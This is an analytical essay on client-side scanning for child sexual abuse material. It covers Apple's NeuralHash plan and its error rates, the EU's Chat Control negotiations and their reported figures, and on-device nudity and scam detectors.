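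| Error rate per photo | Expected false matches in a million photos | Lowest threshold that meets the target | Chance of reaching 30 false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 million (Apple's test) | 0.03 | 6 | negligible |
| 1 in a million (Apple's assumption) | 1 | 15 | negligible |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 40 | about 1 in 4 million |

Apple set its threshold of 30 matches by assuming a photo library larger than any customer had. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, by the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla, notes that working backwards from the threshold gives a library of roughly six million photos. Rescorla thought Apple's method was reasonable as long as nobody was trying to cause false matches.

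Apple addressed the base-rate problem with a threshold. Requiring many matches on a single account made false alarms extremely rare without making NeuralHash more accurate. But the threshold also meant ignoring small collections, and the calculated false-alarm rate depends heavily on the errors being independent.

Real photo libraries are full of near-duplicates, such as ten pictures of the same birthday cake, and a perceptual hash is supposed to give similar pictures the same code. If one of the ten falsely matches something on the list, the others probably will too. Suppose a library of a million photos consists of 100,000 bursts of ten, and that all ten photos in a burst match or none do. The expected number of falsely matching bursts is 0.1, and three would produce 30 matches. The chance of at least three is about one in 6,500. Counting photos with the same hash as a single match would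 remove most of the effect. Even without that correction, the second hash and a human reviewer would still check the matches, so the likelier harm is that a stranger at Apple would see thumbnails of someone's harmless photos.

Errors can also cluster because the hash fails to distinguish some kinds of picture more often than others. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 pairs of clearly different pictures with identical NeuralHashes. If all 96 bits behaved like coin tosses, they would have needed about 280 trillion photos to expect one such pair. They found none among the same number of pictures without people. Heavy blurring raised the count for faces from 12 to 270. Apple reproduced all their results.

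Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's figures aren't directly comparable with Apple's, because they compared the celebrity portraits with one another and not with a fixed list. They made about 20 billion comparisons and found one false match per 1.7 billion. Against a list of a million similar portraits, this rate would produce a false match for about one photo in 1,700, far above Apple's worst case. But celebrity portraits look unusually alike, and Apple's test against NCMEC's list found only three errors in 100 million photos. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to CSAM data to help with a more realistic test, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. Their result does show that a parent with a huge collection of baby pictures may face a higher-than-average risk of false matches.

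PhotoDNA's accuracy is also less certain than its reputation suggests. In 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid decided that a suitable hash should misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion and recognise at least 99% of abuse images. The European Commission later repeated the one-in-50-billion figure, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a report by Farid that didn't explain how he estimated it. At the stricter of two settings they tested, PhotoDNA produced one false match among the faces and missed 24% of the duplicates and close variants. At the looser setting it produced 32 false matches and missed 18%. NeuralHash missed about 65%. Some of these "duplicates" were separate shots of the same person in nearly the same pose, which a scanner for known images doesn't need to catch, so the miss rates probably overstate how often exact copies would be missed.

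### Deliberate errors

Apple had installed an early version of NeuralHash on iPhones before it announced the plan, and outsiders took about two weeks to reconstruct it. Within 48 hours of the code being published, people had made innocent-looking images whose hashes matched those of other pictures. *Bugs in our Pockets* warns that protesters or abusers could use such images to swamp Apple with false alarms. Apple had anticipated the problem, and its main defence was the second hash. Because that hash would run only on Apple's servers, attackers couldn't study it on a phone, and Apple could replace it if it leaked. A reviewer would also see that the pictures weren't CSAM. Sending out thousands of such images might have wasted Apple's time, but would probably not have got innocent people reported.

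Apple had no comparable defence against evasion. One team found that a nearly imperceptible change prevented a match for 99.9% of the images they studied. Loosening the match to catch altered copies would have flagged far more pictures than people could review. An offender could also avoid the system by turning off iCloud Photos, because the plan covered only photos being uploaded there. Apple deliberately gave users that choice, which made the scanning easier to defend as a condition of using its storage service but less effective against anyone who knew about it.

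The plan could still have caught careless offenders, and there may be many of them. In the journal version of their paper, Abelson and colleagues (2024) note that Facebook reported more than 20 million cases of suspected CSAM in a single year, even though people could easily know that it scanned. They also complain that nobody publishes proper figures on how many reports lead to an investigation, a prosecution or a conviction. Without such figures, it is hard to say how many children Apple's plan would have helped.

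### Who could change the list

Apple specified precisely what would trigger an alarm and what the alarm would disclose, but its critics worried more about who could change the trigger. The software would compare one set of codes with another, and the comparison would work the same way whatever the pictures showed. Educated Guesswork remarked that Apple could add the code for a well-known piece of digital art to the set and find everyone who had copied it.

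The 14 computer scientists who wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*, several of them pioneers of modern cryptography, made this their central complaint. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Client-side scanning lets someone search every user's device without a warrant or any suspicion.
2. Only policy limits the search to CSAM, and only the lack of a software update limits it to still images.
3. Governments can order companies to search for other things, and companies often obey governments in countries where they have customers or staff.
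4. Users can't check what is on the list, because the images are illegal to publish.
5. So nobody can guarantee that such a system will stay narrow.

They had examples for the third step. Apple had moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. From 2009, China had also required every new PC to carry Green Dam, a program that scanned people's own machines. China advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities.

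Apple's two-jurisdiction rule was meant to stop a government from slipping political images into the list. The critics replied that governments can collude, and asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. Rescorla had the same doubt about the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He added that giving every phone the same list doesn't rule out entries aimed at a particular country, since Apple could include every government's images and sort the matches by country on its servers.

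Human review was a better safeguard against misuse of the list. Apple's reviewers would not see which listed image a photo had matched. They would only judge whether the thumbnails showed CSAM, so a photo of a protest leader would go to Apple's engineers instead of the police. A government would have to corrupt the list in two jurisdictions and then force Apple to tell its reviewers what else to report. Apple promised to refuse both kinds of request. Human review makes secret misuse much harder but does little against an open legal order, which would also bind the reviewers. The critics added that a government could press Apple to lower the threshold of 30 matches.

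Apple could already spy on its customers by sending a malicious update to their phones. Rescorla largely accepted this. He wrote that anyone who buys an Apple device has to trust Apple to some extent, and he doubted how much it helped to make one component verifiable. This weakens the claim that scanning creates an entirely new power. But a company that has never built a scanner can tell a government that it has no such tool, and that building one would take months and cause a public row. Once the scanner is on a billion phones, the government only has to ask for additions to the list. *Bugs in our Pockets* makes a related point about cost. A wiretap in the United States cost $119,000 on average in 2020, which discourages the police from using one casually, whereas adding another item to a list would cost almost nothing.

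The paper also argues, correctly, that more software, and more organisations with influence over it, give hackers and corrupt insiders more places to attack. Its claim that client-side scanning is bulk interception and should be treated legally like wiretapping is more doubtful for Apple's design, which would have revealed nothing about nearly all of its users. Those users would lose privacy on a control account of privacy, but not on an access account. Much of the paper concerns broader systems that scan text or report to the police automatically, and not all of its criticisms of them apply to a design that only checks photos bound for iCloud against known images.

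### The case for scanning

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, gave the fullest reply in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). They argued that online platforms have increased the scale of existing abuse and made new kinds possible. Many companies look for abuse and refer evidence to the police, but end-to-end encryption would stop much of that work. They rejected the idea that society must choose between children's safety and everyone's privacy, and saw no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many situations. To keep governments from misusing the list of hashes, they proposed having child-protection groups decide what went on it and publishing it in a form that outsiders could audit.

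Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, welcomed the paper for widening the debate but disagreed with its remedy. In *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022), he argued that policy should start from the needs of children at risk of violence, not those of intelligence agencies and the firms that sell scanning software. The later version of *Bugs in our Pockets*, which he co-wrote, has some evidence for that view. Most threats to children come from family members, friends and classmates. Only 1–2% of child-welfare cases involve an imminent risk of serious harm, and many of the others need a social worker more than a police officer. *Bugs in our Pockets* concludes that child protection can't be reduced to "thirty strikes and you're out".

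Anderson's point is a good reason to expect scanning alone to rescue few children, but it isn't a reason to let known images circulate. The Heat Initiative, an American child-safety group that began a public campaign against Apple in 2023, made that its main argument. It asked Apple to find, report and remove known CSAM in iCloud, and to give users a better way to report abuse. For people whose abusers photographed them, every new copy is a further violation, whether or not finding it leads the police to a child in danger. A company could in principle block known images without identifying their owners or telling anyone, though this would rescue nobody.

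Cryptographers have since tried to make the list itself more trustworthy. Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University, in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), designed three checks that could be added to a system like Apple's:

- **Approval.** The company can prove that named outside groups have approved every entry on the list, without showing anyone the list.
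- **Exclusion.** The company can prove that a particular lawful image, such as a famous protest photograph, isn't on the list.
- **Notification.** Users eventually find out if a false match exposed one of their photos.

The first two use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Apple had offered something weaker, an audit in a secure room on its own campus, and Rescorla was surprised that the company hadn't used a proof anyone could check. Before Apple's announcement, Kulshrestha and Mayer had built a similar system for encrypted messages, and they warned publicly that a government could use it for other purposes.

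Their later checks address the fourth step of the critics' argument better than the third. They would make it much harder to change the list secretly, and would let users find out about mistakes that the company might prefer to keep quiet. But proof that an organisation approved an entry can't show that the entry depicts abuse, and the exclusion check helps only with images that somebody thinks to ask about. The list would still pass the approval check if a government openly required its own censors to be among the approving groups.

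### Withdrawal and lawsuits

Opposition came quickly. More than 90 civil society groups urged Apple to drop the plan, according to *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes*, from the Washington think tank New America. Some of the anger may have come from confusion with a separate feature, announced the same day, that warns children about nude pictures in messages. Apple delayed the launch after what *Bugs in our pockets?* (2021), a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, called "widespread pushback".

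In December 2022 Apple told the magazine *WIRED* that it would not go ahead with the plan. At about the same time, it announced that customers could choose end-to-end encryption for most of their iCloud data, including photos. Some observers had guessed in 2021 that Apple wanted on-device matching so it could offer this encryption without giving abusers a safe place to store images.

Apple explained more fully why it had dropped the plan in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, which *WIRED* published. Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He also feared a "slippery slope of unintended consequences", in which searching for one kind of content would lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search encrypted messages. Critics had already made these arguments,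 and two years earlier Apple had published a detailed review claiming that its design met nearly all of them. The letter didn't identify a flaw in that review. Apple seems to have changed its mind mainly about what governments would ask for once the system existed, which no security proof could have settled. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose that the company hasn't disclosed.

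The decision has since led to lawsuits against Apple. In December 2024 a woman whose childhood abuse images were still circulating sued the company in a federal court in California. She argued that Apple's products were defective because it had announced a way to find such images and then failed to use it. Her lawyers said that 2,680 victims could be eligible to join, with total damages of more than $1.2 billion. In February 2026 West Virginia became the first state to sue over the issue, seeking damages and an order requiring Apple to adopt effective detection. Apple has answered such criticism by pointing to its other child-safety features and saying that it can protect children without giving up users' privacy.

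Apple's opponents often cite the number of reports that companies make to NCMEC. In 2023 Apple made 267, Google about 1.5 million and Meta about 30.6 million. The gap suggests that Apple's decision left a great deal of CSAM unfound, though it doesn't measure how much each company stores, because a company that doesn't look for CSAM will have little to report.

American law requires companies to report the CSAM they discover, but doesn't require them to search for it. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies acting on their own initiative, which is why the Federal Express employees in *Jacobsen* could open the damaged parcel without a warrant. If a state used a court order to force Apple to scan, defendants could argue that Apple was searching on the state's behalf and ask judges to throw out the evidence.

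## European rules on scanning private messages

European Union law determines whether a company may scan its customers' messages at all, and legislators have argued about the rules for more than five years. Most of them want a narrow system, but they disagree about whether that means looking for less material or searching fewer people. They are negotiating a permanent law, the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which its opponents call Chat Control.

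### Known images, new images and grooming

Images already identified as CSAM are the easiest thing to look for. Hash matching, as in Apple's plan, relies on a person's earlier judgement of the same picture.

A new image is not on any list of known abuse images, so a classifier has to judge whether it shows a child and whether it is sexual. That judgment can depend on facts the image doesn't show, such as who took it and why. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse wanted pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's cloud, where a classifier flagged them, and Google reported him and closed his account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* in 2022, calling him Mark. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photos and his phone number. The police obtained his searches, location history,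 messages and files from Google and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

European law allows companies to scan messages with the same kind of classifier that flagged Mark's pictures, which were in storage in America. Human review didn't protect him either. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash in the pictures. As with Justice Souter's suitcase, the mistaken alarm led to a wider search. The reviewers went through the rest of Mark's account and found a family video that they also considered suspicious.

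Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them, is even harder to recognise. Often no single message is illegal, and the crime lies in what the adult intends. Software therefore has to examine the whole conversation, estimate the participants' ages and calculate a score. If the score passes a cut-off, a reviewer reads the conversation, including the child's messages. The argument in *Caballes* applies to known abuse images because they are contraband, but it doesn't extend to conversations that resemble grooming, which may be innocent exchanges such as those between a girl and her swimming coach.

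Errors and intrusion therefore both grow as the search widens from known images to new ones and then to text, but so does the chance of helping a child in time. A known image may be twenty years old, while a new one may show a child who is being abused now, and a reviewer who spots grooming may prevent the abuse. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, suspended 7,720 European accounts in 2023. Of these, 6,780 were for soliciting or exploiting a child, 938 for sharing new CSAM, and two for sharing known CSAM, the only category Yubo could have scanned for under a law that allowed only hash matching.

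### From the 2021 exemption to the 2026 regulation

A 2002 EU directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. It didn't cover messaging apps and webmail until December 2020, when a legal definition was changed to include them. Some companies had been scanning messages for years and now needed permission to continue. In July 2021 the EU gave them a temporary exemption, which it later extended to 3 April 2026. The exemption allowed companies to look for grooming and for known and new images of child sexual abuse, but didn't require them to.

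In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed letting authorities issue detection orders, which would require a service to search its users' content even if the service was end-to-end encrypted. Parliament responded in 2023 that each order should be a last resort, need a judge's approval, have a time limit, and cover only suspects. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took until 26 November 2025 to agree on a position. It dropped compulsory scanning and proposed permanently allowing voluntary scanning.

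Under the Council's version, companies would also have to assess the risks of their services and take preventive measures. Critics thought this would indirectly make scanning compulsory again. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the campaigning site Reclaim the Net, which argued that the rules would reward or penalise services according to whether they "volunteered". That is a reasonable concern for a company that depends on a regulator's goodwill, although such pressure is much weaker than an order to scan.

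Talks on the permanent law had barely begun when the exemption was about to expire. The Commission proposed extending it by two years and the Council accepted the proposal unchanged, but negotiations with Parliament collapsed on 16 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown content by a single vote, according to the campaigner Patrick Breyer. The exemption lapsed on 3 April. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning and complained of the EU's "irresponsible failure", according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*. Andre Meister, a journalist at the German digital-rights news site Netzpolitik, considered their scanning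 illegal from that point at the latest.

The Council tried again in July with its own text. At second reading, Parliament can amend or reject it only with a majority of all its members, so every absence helps the Council. On 9 July members considered 31 amendments and adopted five wholly or in part (Council of the EU, *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval on 23 July, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 now permits voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028.

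The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), still covers all three targets but sets conditions:

- **Encryption.** The permission does not extend to communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The future tense matters, because client-side scanning examines a message before the phone encrypts it.
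- **Human review.** A person must confirm new images and suspected grooming before the company reports them. Matches with known images need no such confirmation.
- **Grooming.** Software must rely on objective risk factors, such as a difference in age and the likely involvement of a child.
- **Text.** Software may detect patterns that point to abuse but must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content".

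The condition on text is the strangest, because it is hard to see how a program could recognise grooming without in some sense working out what the conversation is about. Perhaps the legislators meant that the program may produce only a score, so that no person learns the substance unless the score is high. That would satisfy an access account of privacy but not a control account, because the program would still process the whole conversation without the participants' consent. The regulation's preamble is closer to the control account, since it accepts that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, including those who are never flagged.

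### What the companies and the police have counted

Companies that used the exemption had to report their error rates. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), its second evaluation of voluntary scanning, collects their figures for 2023 and 2024. Only five companies reported, and they measured errors in different ways.

| Company | What it counted as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
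|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matches that its reviewers rejected | 1.14% | 0.54% |
| Meta | Items restored, as a share of items acted on | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Yubo | Flags for new CSAM or grooming that moderators didn't act on | 20% | 13% |
| Microsoft | Too little data to calculate | – | – |

LinkedIn, the fifth, found only three items in two years. Google's figure is the most useful because people checked what the software had flagged. In 2024 they rejected 10 of 1,834 items. Meta's figure is closer to a minimum, because a wrongly flagged item counts as a correct detection if the user didn't appeal. Meta acted on 1.5 million items that year, users appealed about 76,900 of those decisions, and Meta restored about 1,800 items.

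Yubo's figures support the expectation that classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching. Still, it is impressive for 87% of grooming alarms to be correct. Yubo probably benefits from a high base rate of grooming, since an app full of teenagers attracts groomers.

The Commission confuses two measures of accuracy when it discusses classifiers for new images. It writes that Thorn, an American non-profit that makes detection software, can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of alarms that are real, whereas the false positive rate is the share of harmless images wrongly flagged. The campaign group EDRi (2024) cites reporting by the journalist Alexander Fanta that, at the 0.1% setting, the classifier misses one abuse image in five. If so, its precision is 99% only when about 11% of the images it examines are CSAM. Microsoft identified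 about 26,000 items of CSAM among the 9.6 billion items it processed in 2024, fewer than three in a million. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of those 9.6 billion items would produce 9.6 million false alarms, around 370 for every item of CSAM identified. Not all of the items were images, and Microsoft could choose a stricter setting, but the classifier would then miss more than one abuse image in five.

Police figures look much worse than the companies'. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, received 205,728 reports in 2024 and judged about 48% of them irrelevant under German criminal law. Danish police received 10,918 reports that year and opened 2,097 cases. These numbers are compatible with Google's half a per cent, because a correct match can still be useless to the police. American companies report what American law defines as CSAM, and Sweden told the Commission that several reports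 may concern one user and that some don't describe a crime in the country that receives them. Irrelevant reports still intrude on people's privacy, since about 99,000 of the German ones gave the police private material that revealed no crime under German law.

The number of children scanning has helped is even less certain. Austria identified six children in 2024 through reports from NCMEC, the American clearing house, and received 18,276 reports that year. Germany's total of 19,344 children includes victims of abuse with no connection to the internet. Portugal sent no data. Small numbers don't prove that the reports were worthless, since many images show children in other countries whom the local police can't identify. Lithuania said this was true of most of its investigations.

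The European Commission concluded that thousands of children had been identified and that voluntary reporting appeared to contribute significantly to protecting them. It also admitted that it had too little data to determine definitively whether the exemption was proportionate, but added that there were "no indications" that it wasn't. Because so much data was missing, there were few indications either way. The Commission's first evaluation, in 2023, had the same gaps.

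Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the lapse in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. In June, Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month and wrote that the lapse had changed nothing. That figure doesn't support so strong a claim, because the BKA had averaged about 17,000 a month in 2024 and reports may have fallen since. Even steady numbers wouldn't show that Europe could do without scanning, since the largest companies had kept doing it.

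Encryption provides a better test. Reports to NCMEC about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of the worldwide fall in reports to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. So scanning does generate a large share of the reports. Again, nobody has counted how many of the missing reports would have led to a child.

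### Child-protection groups and scientists

Supporters of wide scanning point to the scale of the abuse. German police recorded more than 17,000 cases of sexual violence against children in 2025, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehr als 17.000 Fälle sexueller Gewalt gegen Kinder* (2026). NCMEC's reports of grooming in the EU rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to 106,000 in 2024. Some of that rise must reflect better reporting, since a 2024 American law required companies to report grooming, but even the earlier figure represents many children.

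*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by a privacy group, fairly sets out what child-protection organisations want. The Internet Watch Foundation argues that matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy. A coalition of children's rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. Their best argument is that the wider searches are more likely to reach a child in time. They also argue that children's privacy is at stake, because a child whose abuse images circulate has lost more privacy than anyone whose holiday photos are run through a hash function.

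Hundreds of scientists have signed open letters against the plan. In the first, in July 2023, they argued that offenders can evade perceptual hashes with small changes to an image, that classifiers for new images and grooming would make far too many mistakes at this scale, and that scanning on the device would undermine encryption for everyone. A second letter, in May 2024, responded to a proposal to report users only after repeated hits. WhatsApp carried 140 billion messages a day. If one in a hundred needed testing and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, it would raise 1.4 million false alarms daily. The signatories calculated that to reduce these to hundreds, a system would have to wait for at least five hits from statistically independent images or detectors. Apple's threshold of 30 followed the same logic and had the same weakness, since near-duplicate images do not produce independent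 hits.

Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed another letter just before the governments' meeting in December 2026, urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, published that page as part of his campaign against the law.

The scientists have a strong case about classifiers that scan everyone and about encrypted services. Their case is weaker against hash matching on a server that can already read the messages. Google's reviewers rejected very few of its matches, and hash matching, like Apple's plan, can still catch careless offenders even if others evade it. The letters' signatories also want money for education, for hotlines that treat victims well and for other methods with a record of success. Child-protection groups want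 most of those too, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether these measures can replace detection, which they probably can't for a child who tells nobody.

### The talks on permanent rules

By the autumn of 2026 the institutions were further apart on whom to search than on what to search for.

| Proposal | Whose content | What the search covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | Everyone on a service under an order | Known images, new images and grooming | The authorities |
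| Interim regulation, 2026 | Everyone on a service that chooses to scan, except in encrypted chats | Known images, new images and grooming | The company |
| Member states, November 2026 | Everyone on a service that chooses to scan | At least nine states want all three; some want known images only | The company |
| Parliament, November 2026 | Specific users | Known images | A judge |

The member states can call their position narrow because it lets companies choose whether to scan messages, but the people whose messages are scanned have no say. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues in Reuter (2026), *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because the provider chose it. The Council's own lawyers also regard a general search of private communications as unlawful, though they see no problem with scanning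 public posts, according to leaked documents in Meister (2026), *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*.

Parliament's version would leave almost everyone's messages unscanned. Governments reply, with some justification, that it adds little, because the police can already demand a suspect's data from a company and examine it themselves. If a search requires prior suspicion of a user, the system can confirm a danger but rarely discover one. It works more like a search warrant than a narrow detector, and many in Parliament would say that they want it to work that way.

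In June the institutions provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law, the only question that seemed settled. Meister took this to rule out client-side scanning as well. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reported that a sixth round of talks on 29 September ended without agreement on private chats. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), Ireland, which was chairing the Council, then considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators, though it denied having contacted the leaders of the political groups. On 1 December a leaked Irish proposal reopened the question of encryption. The German Bar Association warned that the proposal would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, and so might let companies scan on the device.

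The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the next round of negotiations, planned for 8 December. The negotiators hoped that round would be the last, but Reuter wrote on the afternoon of the ambassadors' meeting that a deal was far from certain. One idea under discussion would combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher, of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft, called this ridiculous, arguing that adding the two sides' demands together is not a compromise.

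If the talks fail, the interim regulation will apply until April 2028. According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), published on a Swedish campaign blog, companies must publish new figures on their false positives from 1 February 2027, and the Commission must evaluate the results a year later. A deal on 8 December would come eight weeks before the first figures are due.

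## On-device detectors: nudity warnings and automatic crash calls

Detectors on phones don't have to do what opponents of the European plans fear, which is report people to companies or the police. An iPhone can check a child's messages for nudity and warn only the child. It can also call an ambulance when its sensors register a car crash and the owner doesn't respond. Both detectors analyse the raw data on the device and disclose very little, so people mostly argue about who should receive the alarm.

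### A warning that only the child sees

Apple released Communication Safety in December 2021. It had announced the feature that August, on the same day as its plan to match photos against known abuse images. A classifier on the child's phone examines pictures and videos the child receives or is about to send, and blurs any that appear to show nudity, without comparing them to a list. The child can then message a trusted adult, leave the conversation, block the sender or read advice. According to the Apple news site MacRumors, a child who taps on the blurred picture learns that it shows parts of the body normally covered by underwear, and that people can use such pictures to hurt someone. Teenagers can still open the picture after confirming their choice.

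Apple receives neither the picture nor any sign that the classifier has flagged one. A detector could hardly disclose less, but this privacy makes the feature difficult to evaluate. Google knows how many of its hash matches were wrong because its reviewers looked at them. Apple can test its classifier in a laboratory, but it can't count the mistakes on children's phones or learn how many children heeded a warning.

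In some countries, children can also report the sender of a nude picture in iMessage or a FaceTime video call. The picture then goes to Apple for review, and Apple may pass the report to the police. This lets a child get help from outside the family, but only if the child chooses to report. Apple (2026) announced in June that it would extend its reporting tools worldwide.

In the autumn of 2026 Apple extended the classifier to gore and violence, but not to anything political. New America had warned in 2021 that Apple could extend the filter to other categories, and that governments might want it to find "extremist" content. Because the classifier still alerts only the child, the extension gives no company or government new information about anyone. Adding a political image to Apple's photo-matching list would have been far more dangerous, because matches could have led to a report.

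### The notice to parents

Apple originally planned for the phone to also notify the parent who managed the family's account if a child under 13 viewed or sent a flagged picture despite the warnings. The notice would not include the picture. This seems like a modest disclosure, because the parent is responsible for the child and would learn only a single fact.

The critics' main objection was that some parents are dangerous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, accepted that the vast majority of parents have their children's interests at heart, but pointed out that sexual assault is most likely to happen in the home or family and that parents are more likely than strangers to produce CSAM. A notice to parents could lead to mistreatment in an abusive household, or reveal to hostile parents that their child is gay. The ACLU's *Coalition Letter to Apple* (2021),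 in which civil society groups opposed Apple's plans, warned of "disastrous consequences for many children".

New America added that Apple couldn't verify who was a child, so an abusive husband could enter a false birth date for his wife and learn something about the pictures on her phone. The classifier would also make mistakes, since nobody has built a filter that reliably separates pornography from medical pictures, fine art and people in swimwear. Blurring a holiday photo by mistake is a small nuisance, but sending a notice about it could start an argument.

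These arguments don't show that the notice would have harmed more children than it helped. Many 11-year-olds who receive sexual pictures from an adult need a parent to know, and some will be too ashamed to say anything. But the phone can't distinguish a parent who would help from one who would hurt the child. Apple removed the notice before release, after advocacy groups criticized it. Apple later stated that the phone sends no notification "to the parent or anyone else".

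Since a change Apple made in 2024, a child under 13 has needed a parent to enter a passcode before opening a flagged picture, if the parents have set one (TidBITS, *Communication Safety requires a Screen Time password in latest systems*, 2024). In the latest version, the parent can also uncover part of the picture with a slider before deciding. No message goes to anyone if a child taps on a picture out of curiosity. This is a better compromise than the notice, but if the child leaves the picture blurred and says nothing, the parents won't learn that somebody is sending such pictures.

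### From blurring to blocking

A warning works only if the child feels able to heed it, and a child whom an adult is grooming or blackmailing may not, however clear the warning is. This is the best argument for the British government's demand that phones block nude pictures instead of blurring them.

In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, the UK government gave Apple and Google three months from 8 June 2026 to act. The government complained that existing protections didn't cover the camera, search or many third-party apps, and reported that 91% of online child sexual abuse reports in 2024 contained images that children had made of themselves, often under pressure. The Internet Watch Foundation runs a service that helps children get such images removed. It received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025, according to the government's *UK to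 have world's strongest online child safety laws*.

On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that the companies had made progress on "blocking – not blurring", but not enough. She promised legislation as soon as possible in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, but said the government would reconsider if the companies acted first. The law would make it "impossible" for anyone under 18 to take, view or send a nude image on any part of the device. Phones would have the filter on by default, and only adults who had verified their age could turn it off. Heise online's *Britain wants to force Apple and Google to block nude photos* reports that Germany has already passed a rule requiring pornography filters in operating systems from December 2027.

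The British plan wouldn't send anybody's pictures to a company, and the government insists that firms must not collect any data, so the detector would disclose as little as Communication Safety does. But a wrong block is more serious than a wrong warning, because a teenager can tap through the warning. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* mentions the companies' concern about holiday photos and pictures sent to a doctor. No classifier catches everything, so blocking nearly all nude images would require a low cut-off, which would block more of these harmless pictures.

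The plan would also reduce privacy outside the detector, because adults who want an unfiltered phone would have to prove their age. The government, not Apple, would decide what phones must block. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called client-side scanning "the least evil approach" but warned that it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages. Once a law requires such a scanner, a later government could seek to add another category, much as Apple's critics feared with its list.

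The case for blocking seems strongest when a child is about to send a picture, because nobody can reliably get it back afterwards. Blocking could deprive a blackmailer of the material he needs, but it wouldn't alert anyone to him, and he could continue threatening the child in text.

### Scam warnings during phone calls

Google's Scam Detection gives a similar warning to adults. If a caller asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone sounds an alert, vibrates and displays a button to end the call. The analysis runs on the phone, which neither stores the conversation nor sends it to Google.

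Google launched the feature for calls in beta in late 2024. By 2026 it was available on Pixel phones in a dozen countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the United States, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. Users must turn it on. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that a similar feature for text messages is on by default, because messages are already stored on the phone whereas speech normally disappears. The phone beeps at the start of a monitored call and every few minutes afterwards to tell the other person that software is analysing their words. This partly satisfies a control account of privacy, but it also alerts scammers to the monitoring.

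The detector never runs on calls with the user's contacts, and it monitors other calls only if they already look suspicious. This raises the share of monitored calls that are scams, which should reduce the share of alarms that are false. But the detector misses scammers who fake a contact's number.

Google's *Use Scam Detection* warns that the feature is "not 100% accurate" but gives no error rate. In Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature* (2024), a journalist had a colleague ring him from a hidden number. The colleague pretended to be his bank, offered a prize in return for gift cards and asked him to wire money abroad. None of these calls produced an alert, even when the journalist read out his Social Security number. Google then supplied a script meant to trigger one, and it worked once in two attempts. The company said it preferred to warn people only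 when it was almost certain, because frequent false alarms would teach them to ignore the alert. That is a sensible reason for a high cut-off, but a high cut-off can also miss scams like these. The test used an early version, so today's phones may do better.

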